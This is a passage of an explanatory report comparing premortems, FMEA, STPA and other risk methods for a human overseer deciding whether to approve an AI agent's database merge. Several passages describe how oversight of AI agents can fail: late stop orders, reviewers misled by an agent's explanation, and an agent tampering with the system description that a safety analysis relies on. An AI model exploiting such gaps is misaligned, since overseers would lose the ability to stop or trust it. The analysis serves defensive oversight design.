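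In one of Klein's examples, a team was planning to give new algorithms to the military staff who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops that some staff used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team used it.

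### Causes are not regrets

In a premortem, people list what could have caused a failure, without considering how anyone would feel about it or whether another option would have turned out better. The list can therefore include causes that would give the overseer little reason for self-blame, such as a power cut halfway through the merge. It will also miss some regrets, such as having cancelled the merge and lost everything it would have gained, because the premortem assumes that the merge ran and failed.

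This omission matters less if the team has already decided to go ahead, which is when the business writers Koller and Lovallo recommend holding a premortem. They see it as a way to reduce a project's risks, not to reopen the decision, and say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman guessed that a premortem would usually lead people to improve a plan rather than abandon it, in a remark quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017).

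The overseer hasn't decided yet, and cancelling is one of the options. If they want to use premortems to choose, they should do one for each option. For cancelling, the leader might say, "It is a year from now, and cancelling the merge was an expensive mistake. What happened?"

### Why assuming failure might help

The usual explanation is that people find a definite event easier to explain than a possible one. Gulf Times' *hindsight its not just for past events* attributes this idea to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that we can imagine the causes of a single outcome in more detail than the causes of several. An overseer who considers what might go wrong has to think about many futures, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Once they assume that the merge failed, they have only one outcome to explain. According to Dingman, Klein emphasises this certainty in his training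 sessions by telling people that he has a crystal ball, has seen the project fail and knows that it is true.

Premortems may also make it easier to disagree. McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation MITRE, recalls a class in which Klein gave people time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. In a premortem, the task is to find fault, so criticism no longer looks disloyal. Participants can also start to compete, and at an earlier session McDermott had felt pressure to say something insightful. That pressure could lead people to suggest far-fetched causes as well as useful ones.

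People will speak freely only if they trust everyone who might see the list. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warn that support for a plan could weaken if word leaked that officials had even held a premortem. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That would be hard to copy in a company that wants a record of why its overseer approved an AI agent's action.

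Finally, listing reasons for failure may make failure seem more likely and so reduce overconfidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, some before a real exam and others just after they learned their grades. The effect depended on what the thoughts were about and on how hard they were to find. Three ways to fail come to mind easily, but someone who struggles to think of a twelfth may conclude that failure is unlikely. Asking an overseer for a long list could therefore make them more confident. It isn't clear that this would happen if an AI wrote the list, because the overseer wouldn't have to think of the reasons.

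### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened. According to Klein, they found that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

In *The premortem*, Collins describes a study in which people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so the result doesn't show whether people identified the correct ones. An overseer who lists 13 causes of failure instead of 10 may have added three that don't matter.

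Klein's wording has spread anyway. EFCOG's guide says that imagining failure increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives the same figure for identifying the reasons for future outcomes, as does a management textbook from the City University of New York. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a paper about using AI to help people prepare for meetings, claims more broadly that premortems "have been shown to improve collaborative outcomes".

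In a premortem, people imagine that failure is certain and has already happened. The certainty probably matters more than the past tense. Collins emphasises it in describing the 1989 result, and the report of a later premortem experiment also credits it. The past tense could still help, because people may imagine past events in more specific terms. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) reports four experiments in which people imagined future events as more typical of their kind than past ones. But this difference arises partly because real history limits what people can imagine about the past. An invented failure has no such history, so the past tense may help less in a premortem.

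### Confidence falls

Evidence that certainty matters comes from *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. Collins reports that the premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. Students in both the premortem and cons-only groups looked only for problems, so the extra drop in the premortem group presumably came from assuming that the plan had failed. When students went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

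In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence in a smaller experiment. They asked 53 students to consider a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had completely failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer who works alone, although a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

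Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment could establish that. Suppose the overseer thinks the merge has a 95% chance of being sound, and a premortem lowers that to 90%. Approving is the best option only above 92.5%, so the overseer now tests the merge instead. On average, this change leaves the company 50 better off if the true chance is 80%, but 10 worse off if it is 95%.

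The largest set of studies, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), found a side effect. It included three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball results (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or guessed how many anagrams they would solve (85). Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome that the instructions didn't describe as good or bad, or did no exercise. In most of the studies, participants could then try to improve their result, for example by researching the teams and updating their prediction, before rating their confidence.

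The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their result.

Luck does decide many basketball games, so some of those explanations may have been correct, but they gave people little to act on. An overseer doing a premortem could likewise write "the old records were a mess", which may be true, instead of "I never asked for a sample of the old records", which suggests something to do before tonight. Questions about regret may have an advantage here, because "What will you wish you had checked?" directs the overseer to something within their control. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of question, and doing so would be a good test of whether asking about regret adds anything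 to simply looking for causes.

### More risks, usually

Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise, which also directs attention to failure. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure or solutions they produced. In the other, 82 people considered a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons. The premortem may help more when people don't know the plan well, but the experiments differed in other ways too. In both, the methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with enough time might benefit from using both.

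EFCOG's guide reports much larger numbers from real projects. Over almost eight years, 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, produced 1,232 risks. A typical session took about three hours and produced 32 risks, though the number ranged from 11 to 60. The projects' official risk registers eventually contained 425 risks, 74% of which came from premortems. The rest came from later part-by-part reviews of each project, somewhat like failure mode and effects analysis.

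These records have no comparison group. The premortem also came first, so any risk that both methods would have found counted as a premortem finding. Even so, the later reviews added 112 risks, with about the same mix of serious and minor ones, so a premortem that fills several sheets of paper can still miss serious risks.

Not every risk that people wrote down seemed worth tracking, either. EFCOG looked at the risk registers of 19 projects. If these contained all 313 risks that came from premortems, each register held about 16 of them on average, whereas the average project premortem had produced 34. The others may have been duplicates or too minor to include. Sorting through them takes little time compared with a construction project that lasts for years, but an overseer could spend longer on it than on reading the agent's plan.

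### Some evidence of better risks

The best evidence on quality comes from *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016). As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. The researchers trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a torpedo upgrade and recommend changes to the plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that already had a contact fuse.

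A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk that scored above 70 on both counted as a "quality" risk. The premortem teams found significantly more of these than the brainstorming teams and recommended more effective changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the panel could check whether each team named those risks. The premortem teams named them more often. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because it compares the teams' lists with what went wrong in the project.

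The result rests on one scenario and only about 20 teams. The scoring also favoured unusual risks. "Nobody has tested the backup" might be the most important item on the overseer's list, but it would not count as a quality risk if a panel gave it a low score for creativity. The premortem also may not have outperformed brainstorming on every measure. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a dissertation on the comparison, reports that it did so in three of the hypothesis tests.

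This is encouraging for Premise 1, that the important regrets are foreseeable. Other experienced people found some of the risks that the original planners had missed, and did so in less than an hour. But they were engineers and managers working on an engineering problem. An overseer who knows little about databases might do much worse.

### Do the projects turn out better?

Few studies have followed a plan from the premortem to its result. The main exception is *Premortem light*, in which 52 US Army cadets worked in teams on six short field exercises. Each team used a quick version of the premortem for half of the exercises and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and took no longer overall.

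Because each team used both methods, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The study also compared the premortem with the cadets' normal checks, which is a fairer test than comparing it with no checks at all. However, 52 cadets make up only a few teams, and an outdoor exercise that lasts minutes is very different from a database merge. The cadets also found out almost immediately whether their plan worked, which would have helped them learn to use the method.

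The cadets' results seem to conflict with those of Gandhi and colleagues, who found no change in what people did after a premortem. One likely reason is that the cadets could change their plan and carry it out straight away. Someone who has predicted a basketball result can do more research, but can't affect the game. The overseer is more like the cadets in this respect, because the overseer can still tell the agent to make a backup or run a test.

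Recent work has mostly used premortems without testing whether they help. *Implementation of the Acute Inpatient Medicine—High Reliability, Learning Environment, and Workforce Development*, a 2024 plan for a programme in rural US veterans' hospitals, includes a written premortem at the end of each site visit to identify what might hold the programme back. *Teaching to Fail (Before It Happens)* (Parsons and Toombs, 2025) presents the exercise as a way to teach students who design user-facing software. Some AI developers now prompt a language model to imagine that its own answer or action has failed.

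A trial that measured results would have to count lost gains as well as avoided failures. Miller and Rosenblum warn that people can use a premortem to water down or delay a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk, and that a plan with very little risk may also have little or no benefit.

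## Failure mode and effects analysis and other structured methods compared

In a premortem, people write down whichever failures come to mind, so they can easily overlook a whole part of the plan. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team instead works through a system part by part, lists how each part can fail, scores the failures and ranks them for correction. The aerospace and car industries use the method widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

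### Two lines of an FMEA

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the standard steps. For the merge, they would look like this:

1. The company picks a process, usually a risky one, and brings together people who know different parts of it.
2. The team draws a flowchart. Here, the agent finds accounts that belong to the same customer, combines them, deletes the duplicates and writes a report for staff.
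3. For each step, the team lists the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong, with their causes and effects.
4. The team scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it would be to notice). Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number.
5. The team recommends changes, usually starting with the highest numbers.

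Two lines of the result might read:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes live accounts | It matches customers by name alone | Customers lose their accounts for good | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Report has its columns in the wrong order | The template is out of date | Staff spend an hour fixing it | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |

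The report has the higher number, so the team would fix its columns before doing anything about the deleted accounts.

### Why multiplying the scores fails

The scores are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The company could just as well have labelled the two worst levels of severity 10 and 11 instead of 9 and 10. Deleting live accounts would then score 10 × 3 × 7 = 210 and rank first, although nothing about the merge has changed.

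Converting the scores to losses shows how misleading the product can be. Suppose severity 9 stands for a loss of 400 and severity 3 for a loss of 1, while occurrence 3 means one merge in 100 and occurrence 8 means one in five. The detection scores are nearly equal, so we can leave them out. Deleted accounts then cause an average loss of 4 per merge, and bad reports cause an average loss of 0.2. The loss from deleted accounts is 20 times as large, but they have the lower risk priority number.

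Small disagreements also matter too much. If one member of the team thinks the bad report should score 4 for severity, its product rises by 64, to 256. An extra point of severity for the deleted accounts adds only 21. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and that the highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. They also note that 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores, which may describe very different risks. In IT security, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example in which scenarios with the same multiplied score can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

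*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions the detection score because being able to detect a hazard does not obviously make it less severe. That depends on when it is detected. The overseer can stop the merge if a check finds the matching error before the merge runs, but if customers start complaining the next morning, the company can't restore the accounts even though it detected the error quickly. For an irreversible action, the detection score should count only checks that happen beforehand.

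AIAG (2019), an American car industry group, announced a new handbook, written with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority". A team still gives three scores, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying them. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* explains that the team must act on a high-priority failure or improve the controls on it, and should act on a medium-priority one.

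The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Quality Digest (2020) compares a defect that can kill a customer but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3) with one that nobody catches but that only annoys people (3 × 8 × 10). Both multiply to 240, and the new tables are meant to distinguish such cases. The older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, so a company that followed it properly would not have ignored the deleted accounts.

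Action priorities remove the flawed multiplication of scores, but they still depend on people's scores. Many organisations outside the car industry also still multiply scores. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report, uses risk priority numbers while acknowledging that they are not reliably suited to setting priorities. It also says that averaging several raters' scores isn't justified.

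A more basic limitation for the overseer is that FMEA covers only the ways a merge could fail. It has no line for cancelling a sound merge and losing 100, and no score that shows whether a fix is worth making.

### Two teams, two lists

If an FMEA covers a process thoroughly, two competent teams should produce similar lists of possible failures. Shebl and colleagues tested this in 2009 by having teams from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams mapped the same main steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they disagreed about which failures to tackle first.

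The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found the same share of all possible failures, its own 50 would be 34% of a total of about 147. Together the teams named 83 different failures, so both would have missed about 64. The real number could be higher, because both teams were probably more likely to think of the obvious failures. It could be lower if they sometimes described the same failure differently.

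Shebl and colleagues then compared the FMEAs with the trust's own incident reports. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the nine they had not foreseen were missed doses, the most common kind of incident on record. A senior doctor who reviewed the results noticed other failures the teams had left out, including failure to check for allergies.

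The teams' scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may still have been right, since hospital staff don't report everything. But the trust's records already included missed doses, which someone could have found in an afternoon. Before listing what might go wrong with the merge, the overseer's team should read about what went wrong with earlier merges.

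These results weaken Premise 1, that the important regrets are foreseeable. Most of the failures were foreseeable to someone, but no single team foresaw most of them. A second, independent list might therefore be more useful than another hour spent on the first.

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the ranking of failures could depend on the procedure a team used to score them. They suggest that teams agree on scores by discussion instead of calculating them from individual members' scores, because discussion brings disagreements into the open.

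*A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises a team to set aside 10 to 15 hours of meetings for its first FMEA, even on a narrow topic. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter analyses at a children's department in a Finnish hospital, where teams of three to six people completed eight FMEAs in two to four hours each. One of these covered a new electronic patient record system, a case fairly similar to the merge. Three people spent three hours on it and found seven failure modes.

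Staff had proposed 19 topics, though, and dropped seven because nobody had time. The teams planned 52 corrective actions, but the study doesn't show whether patients became safer. An overseer with forty approvals a week could not do an FMEA for each one, but the company could do one for the whole merging process and check each merge against it.

### Hazards when every part works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on a different view of accidents, in which a system can cause harm even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact badly. Its users therefore examine the commands that people and software give and the information those commands are based on.

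Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the merge, one loss is that customers' records disappear, and one hazard is that the agent deletes accounts while no usable backup exists. Next, the analysts draw the control structure: the overseer can approve or stop the agent, the agent changes the databases, and a monitoring program reports back to the overseer. In the third stage, they take each order and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the order to stop the merge, these might be:

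- The overseer doesn't give it, although the agent is deleting live accounts.
- The overseer gives it halfway through a sound merge, which leaves customers split between two databases.
- The overseer gives it too late, after the accounts have gone.
- The overseer keeps the merge on hold for so long that both databases become out of date.

In the fourth stage, the analysts work out how each of these could come about. For example, the order to stop could arrive too late if the monitoring program sends a report every 30 minutes, as its designers intended, and the merge takes only ten. The overseer reads the report at once and the stop button works, but the accounts are already gone. A team that examined the monitor, the overseer and the button separately might find no failure in any of them. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by making the agent wait for a check before its first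 deletion.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an imaginary but typical AI company whose coding agent changes the company's own software. They rejected FMEA as less suited to risks that arise from interactions. In one of their main examples, which resembles the late stop order, the company's safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful, either because the decision procedure is slow or because a warning is stuck in a queue.

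Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. They used the first to study how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a problem. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may end up checking whether the code fits the explanation, and they think this could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. An overseer who begins with the agent's account of the merge could make the same mistake. They used the second method to examine the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. These frameworks named someone who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.

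The study shows that the methods can identify plausible hazards, but it does not show that these hazards occur. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no data on how any company operates. They deliberately did not rank the hazards. They expect other analysts would produce a different set, so STPA may have the same reliability problem as FMEA.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA on a single agent, which makes their work more directly relevant to the merge. Their example agent resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to a colleague. The harm came from using the calendar and email tools together, although each tool worked.

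In their procedure, the analysts first list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting want to hear about changes promptly, so a delay is also a loss. STPA can therefore include losses from doing nothing, as long as someone thinks to list them. For the merge, the sales team might list another year with two databases as a loss.

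The analysts then write rules to prevent the most important losses, and separate software enforces them each time the agent tries to use a tool. The rules forbid some actions, require others, let some go ahead automatically and make others wait for a person's approval. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar agent and had a program search it exhaustively, up to a limited number of steps. Without the rules, the program soon found ways for private data to leak, but with them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

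They tested a model of an agent rather than a working agent, and the guarantee covers only the hazards they wrote into the model. Even so, an enforced rule has a big advantage over a list because it works whether or not the overseer is paying attention. A rule such as "The agent can't delete anything until someone has restored the backup successfully" still applies on the fortieth merge of the week.

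STPA can take a lot of work. In a Google pilot described by Mylius, two engineers spent five months on it part-time. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and there is no comparison with what the same engineers might have found using another method. The effort makes little sense for one merge, but it could well be worthwhile for a system in which agents propose merges every week.

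### Four shorter methods

Several simpler techniques take minutes instead of months. **Considering the opposite** means looking for reasons one's current opinion might be wrong. An overseer who expects the merge to be sound would list reasons it might be faulty, and one who wants to cancel it would list reasons it might be sound. The technique can therefore correct overconfidence and also overcaution, which a premortem on the merge can't correct.

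*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reports that psychologists have studied the technique in other fields, and that thinking about any alternative outcome seems to help about as much as thinking about the opposite one. The medical evidence is limited. Medical students who presented cases in a format that made them explain their reasoning suggested more possible diagnoses, but it isn't clear that they were right more often.

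Hartigan and colleagues also describe experiments that simply told doctors to slow down. In one, the doctors took longer but were no more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about Reb's finding that thinking about regret makes people take longer to decide.

The evidence for **checklists** is better. Hartigan and colleagues cite a study by Haynes in which hospitals that introduced a surgical safety checklist had fewer complications and deaths. A checklist's effect seems to depend on its items. A tool to help doctors recognise their own biases when reading heart traces did not reduce errors overall, although a memory aid for checking one's reasoning did help medical students with written cases. For the merge, "Has anyone restored the backup?" is probably a better item than "Are you overconfident?", because the overseer can find out the answer. But a checklist covers only problems that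 someone has already thought of.

In **devil's advocacy**, one person is assigned to argue against the plan. This can make criticism easier in a team that agrees too quickly, but everyone knows the critic is playing a part. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than assigned devil's advocates. If a database engineer has real doubts about the merge, the overseer should ask that engineer instead of assigning the role to someone without them.

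**Reference-class forecasting** means using the results of similar past cases to predict how a new case will turn out, before considering its details. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed it for large construction projects, which often cost more than their planners expect.

Suppose the agent has done 200 merges and 10 were faulty. At that 5% rate, approving is the best option on average. But suppose 20 of those merges, like tonight's, joined two databases with no customer number in common, and 4 of the 20 were faulty. At a 20% rate, approving is worth nothing on average and testing is worth 50.

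Choosing the reference class is the hard part. The 20 merges are more like tonight's, but with so few of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Most of that range favours testing, so the overseer should probably test. A premortem or an FMEA could help by alerting the overseer to the missing customer number in the first place.

### When a language model drafts the analysis

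An FMEA is a table of short entries about a documented system, so drafting one is a natural task for a language model. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024), an early test on industrial equipment, found that models correctly generated more than half of the key content. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave models diagrams of car systems and compared the results with an expert's answers. The models were 92% accurate at identifying signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate on the scores for severity, occurrence and detection. They were unreliable at inventing new ways to detect a failure, and poor diagrams made their output much worse.

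In the most informative test, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models can add to what experts have found. Their paper, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, covers software that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Experts had already analysed the software twice, and the more recent FMEA had listed 290 possible failures. Staff who knew the software well then used four language models to look for more.

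The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Only 3 of these passed the threshold for high risk. In the top-ranked one, staff skip a safety check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. The other two also concerned unclear responsibility. Users at two hospitals in South Africa agreed such failures were plausible but thought their own procedures made them unlikely.

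The team also scored the 79 failures without discussing the models' scores. The averages were:

| | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection (higher is harder to notice) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models' scores for how often failures would happen were close to the experts', but their scores for severity and difficulty of detection were much higher. An overseer who saw only the models' scores and took the risk priority numbers at face value would think the system three times as risky as the experts rated it.

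Nair and colleagues can't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Experienced staff chose the prompts and guided the models through repeated questions, and the same staff might have found some of the new failures in another meeting without the models. The study also doesn't show what the models missed, because the team removed every failure the earlier FMEAs had found. To measure that, researchers would have to count how many expert-identified failures a model can find by itself.

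*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), which reviews work by El Hassani and colleagues among others, also concludes that models score failures inconsistently and that people need to check the results. Models have improved a great deal since most of these tests (Nair and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so current models may well miss fewer failures and score them better.

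Models can also help people use an existing FMEA. *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (Bahr, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that answers questions about an FMEA for battery production. Ten people tried it and took an average of 1 minute 19 seconds per task, compared with 1 minute 51 seconds using a spreadsheet. In a separate test, most of what the chatbot retrieved was relevant (a precision of 0.82), but it found less than half of the information in the experts' reference answers (a recall of 0.46). An overseer who asks such a chatbot for everything that could go wrong with deletions might get a sensible answer that leaves out half the entries.

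The drafting software can introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report released with unresolved errors. Tampering is a real concern if the agent proposing to run the merge also writes the description the model works from.

### Choosing among the methods

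For tonight's merge, the overseer should start with the agent's record, because the choice between approving and testing depends on a probability that only reference-class forecasting gives. A checklist can then cover known problems, and a short regret list can prompt the overseer to think about what is unusual this time. FMEA and STPA are better for designing the merging process, long before a particular merge needs approval.

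The two-sided regret list is the only one of the five methods below that always includes the downsides of holding back. That is the best reason to use it, since the evidence that it improves decisions is no stronger than the evidence for the other methods.

| Method | Question for the people deciding | Uses probabilities? | Counts the cost of inaction? | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
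| Two-sided regret list | What might you regret about each option? | No | Yes | Probably minutes | More careful decisions in the laboratory; little or no effect of regret questions in large health trials |
| Premortem | The plan has failed. Why? | No | Only with a separate premortem for cancelling | From a few minutes to about 3 hours | More and sometimes better risks in small experiments; few studies of results |
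| FMEA | How could each part fail? | Only as rough scores | No | About 2 to 15 hours of team meetings | Finds real failures, but teams disagree and the scores are unreliable |
| STPA | Which orders could be unsafe, and when? | No | Only if someone lists delay or lost benefits as a loss | Five months part-time for two engineers in Google's pilot; less for a small system | Promising case studies, but no comparison with other methods on the same incidents |
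| Reference-class forecasting | How did similar cases turn out? | Yes | Indirectly, by showing how often cancelling would give up a sound merge | Minutes with a good record, much longer without one | Good evidence that planners are too optimistic; less that the method improves single decisions |

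## When avoiding regret makes people too cautious

A list of regrets could make the overseer's decisions worse. Premise 4 is that the decisions it changes become better, not just more cautious. This is false if the overseer weighs the regret of approving a faulty merge more heavily than the loss deserves, because they will then cancel merges that would have been good for the company on average.

### How extra weight lowers the threshold

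Suppose nobody can test the merge, so the overseer must approve or cancel it. If *q* is the chance of a fault, the average measured regret is 400*q* for approving and 100(1 − *q*) for cancelling. These are equal when *q* is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. The overseer should approve when *q* is below 20%, and comparing the average payoffs gives the same answer.

Suppose the overseer counts regret for a bad approval three times as much as regret for a missed benefit. The loss of 400 then counts as 1,200, and the threshold for cancelling falls to 100/1,300, or about 7.7%. If the chance of a fault is 10%, this overseer cancels, even though approving would gain the company 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average.

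The table shows how this affects a company whose merges have fault probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 20%. At these probabilities, approving every merge would be best.

| Weight on a bad approval | Overseer cancels above | Merges cancelled | Average gain given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None | None |
| 2 | 11.1% | 44% | 20% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 88% | 77% |

The company loses a smaller share of its gains than of its merges because the overseer cancels the riskiest merges, which are worth least.

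In this example, the squared *Q* from regret theory has the same effect as a weight of four. But a convex *Q* magnifies whichever regret is larger. If cancelling could lose 400 and approving only 100, a convex *Q* would make the overseer more inclined to approve, whereas extra weight on action would still push the overseer towards cancelling.

An easy test can hide excessive caution. At a 10% chance of a fault, testing is worth 60 on average and approving is worth 50, so an overseer who tests out of an exaggerated fear of regret still makes the right choice. Giving regret too much weight does more harm when the only alternative to approving is to give up the merge.

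### Do people weigh harm from acting more heavily?

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by failing to act over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes the best-known experiment on this bias, which the two psychologists had published in 1990. People imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and people named the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate.

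Someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept any rate below 10. Most people answered well below 9. Their answers averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. Someone who answers 5 is in effect counting a death from the vaccine twice as heavily as a death from flu. The same weighting would lower the threshold for the merge to 11%.

More detail about the danger can increase this reluctance without changing the odds. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2000), which reprints the full report of the experiment, says that people became more reluctant when they learned that the vaccine was deadly only for a particular risk group. The overall probability of death was the same, and no test could show whether the child belonged to the group. A similar detail about the flu had no effect. An overseer might likewise balk at a merge on hearing that merges fail when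 the old records use a certain date format, even if nobody can check the format tonight and the chance of a fault is still 10%.

Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the person deciding would later learn how the choice turned out.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, disputed the idea that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb argued that flawed measures had made participants in earlier studies look more opposed to vaccination than they were. People chose according to which bad outcome they expected to regret more, which led some to vaccinate and others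 to refuse. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

Baron and Ritov, the original researchers, replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) with new data from better methods that still showed the bias. They conceded that some people have the opposite bias, towards action, but argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority show it. That seems right for oversight, because a company may have only one overseer, and it helps little that most other people would have approved the merge.

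Baron and Ritov also concluded that the bias depends largely on whether someone causes the harm directly, and less on whether they act. The overseer only approves the merge, while the agent deletes the records, so the bias could be weaker than it is for a parent deciding on a vaccine.

A later meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The true average could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

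Vaccination studies, however, mostly find that people expect to regret not vaccinating more than vaccinating. Brewer and colleagues found ten studies that had measured both kinds of anticipated regret, and nine showed this pattern. The average difference across the ten was large (1.11 standard deviations). Brewer and colleagues suggest that this is because doctors recommend vaccination, so refusing it leaves people more open to self-blame. An overseer's regrets may similarly depend on whether the company treats approving or cancelling as normal.

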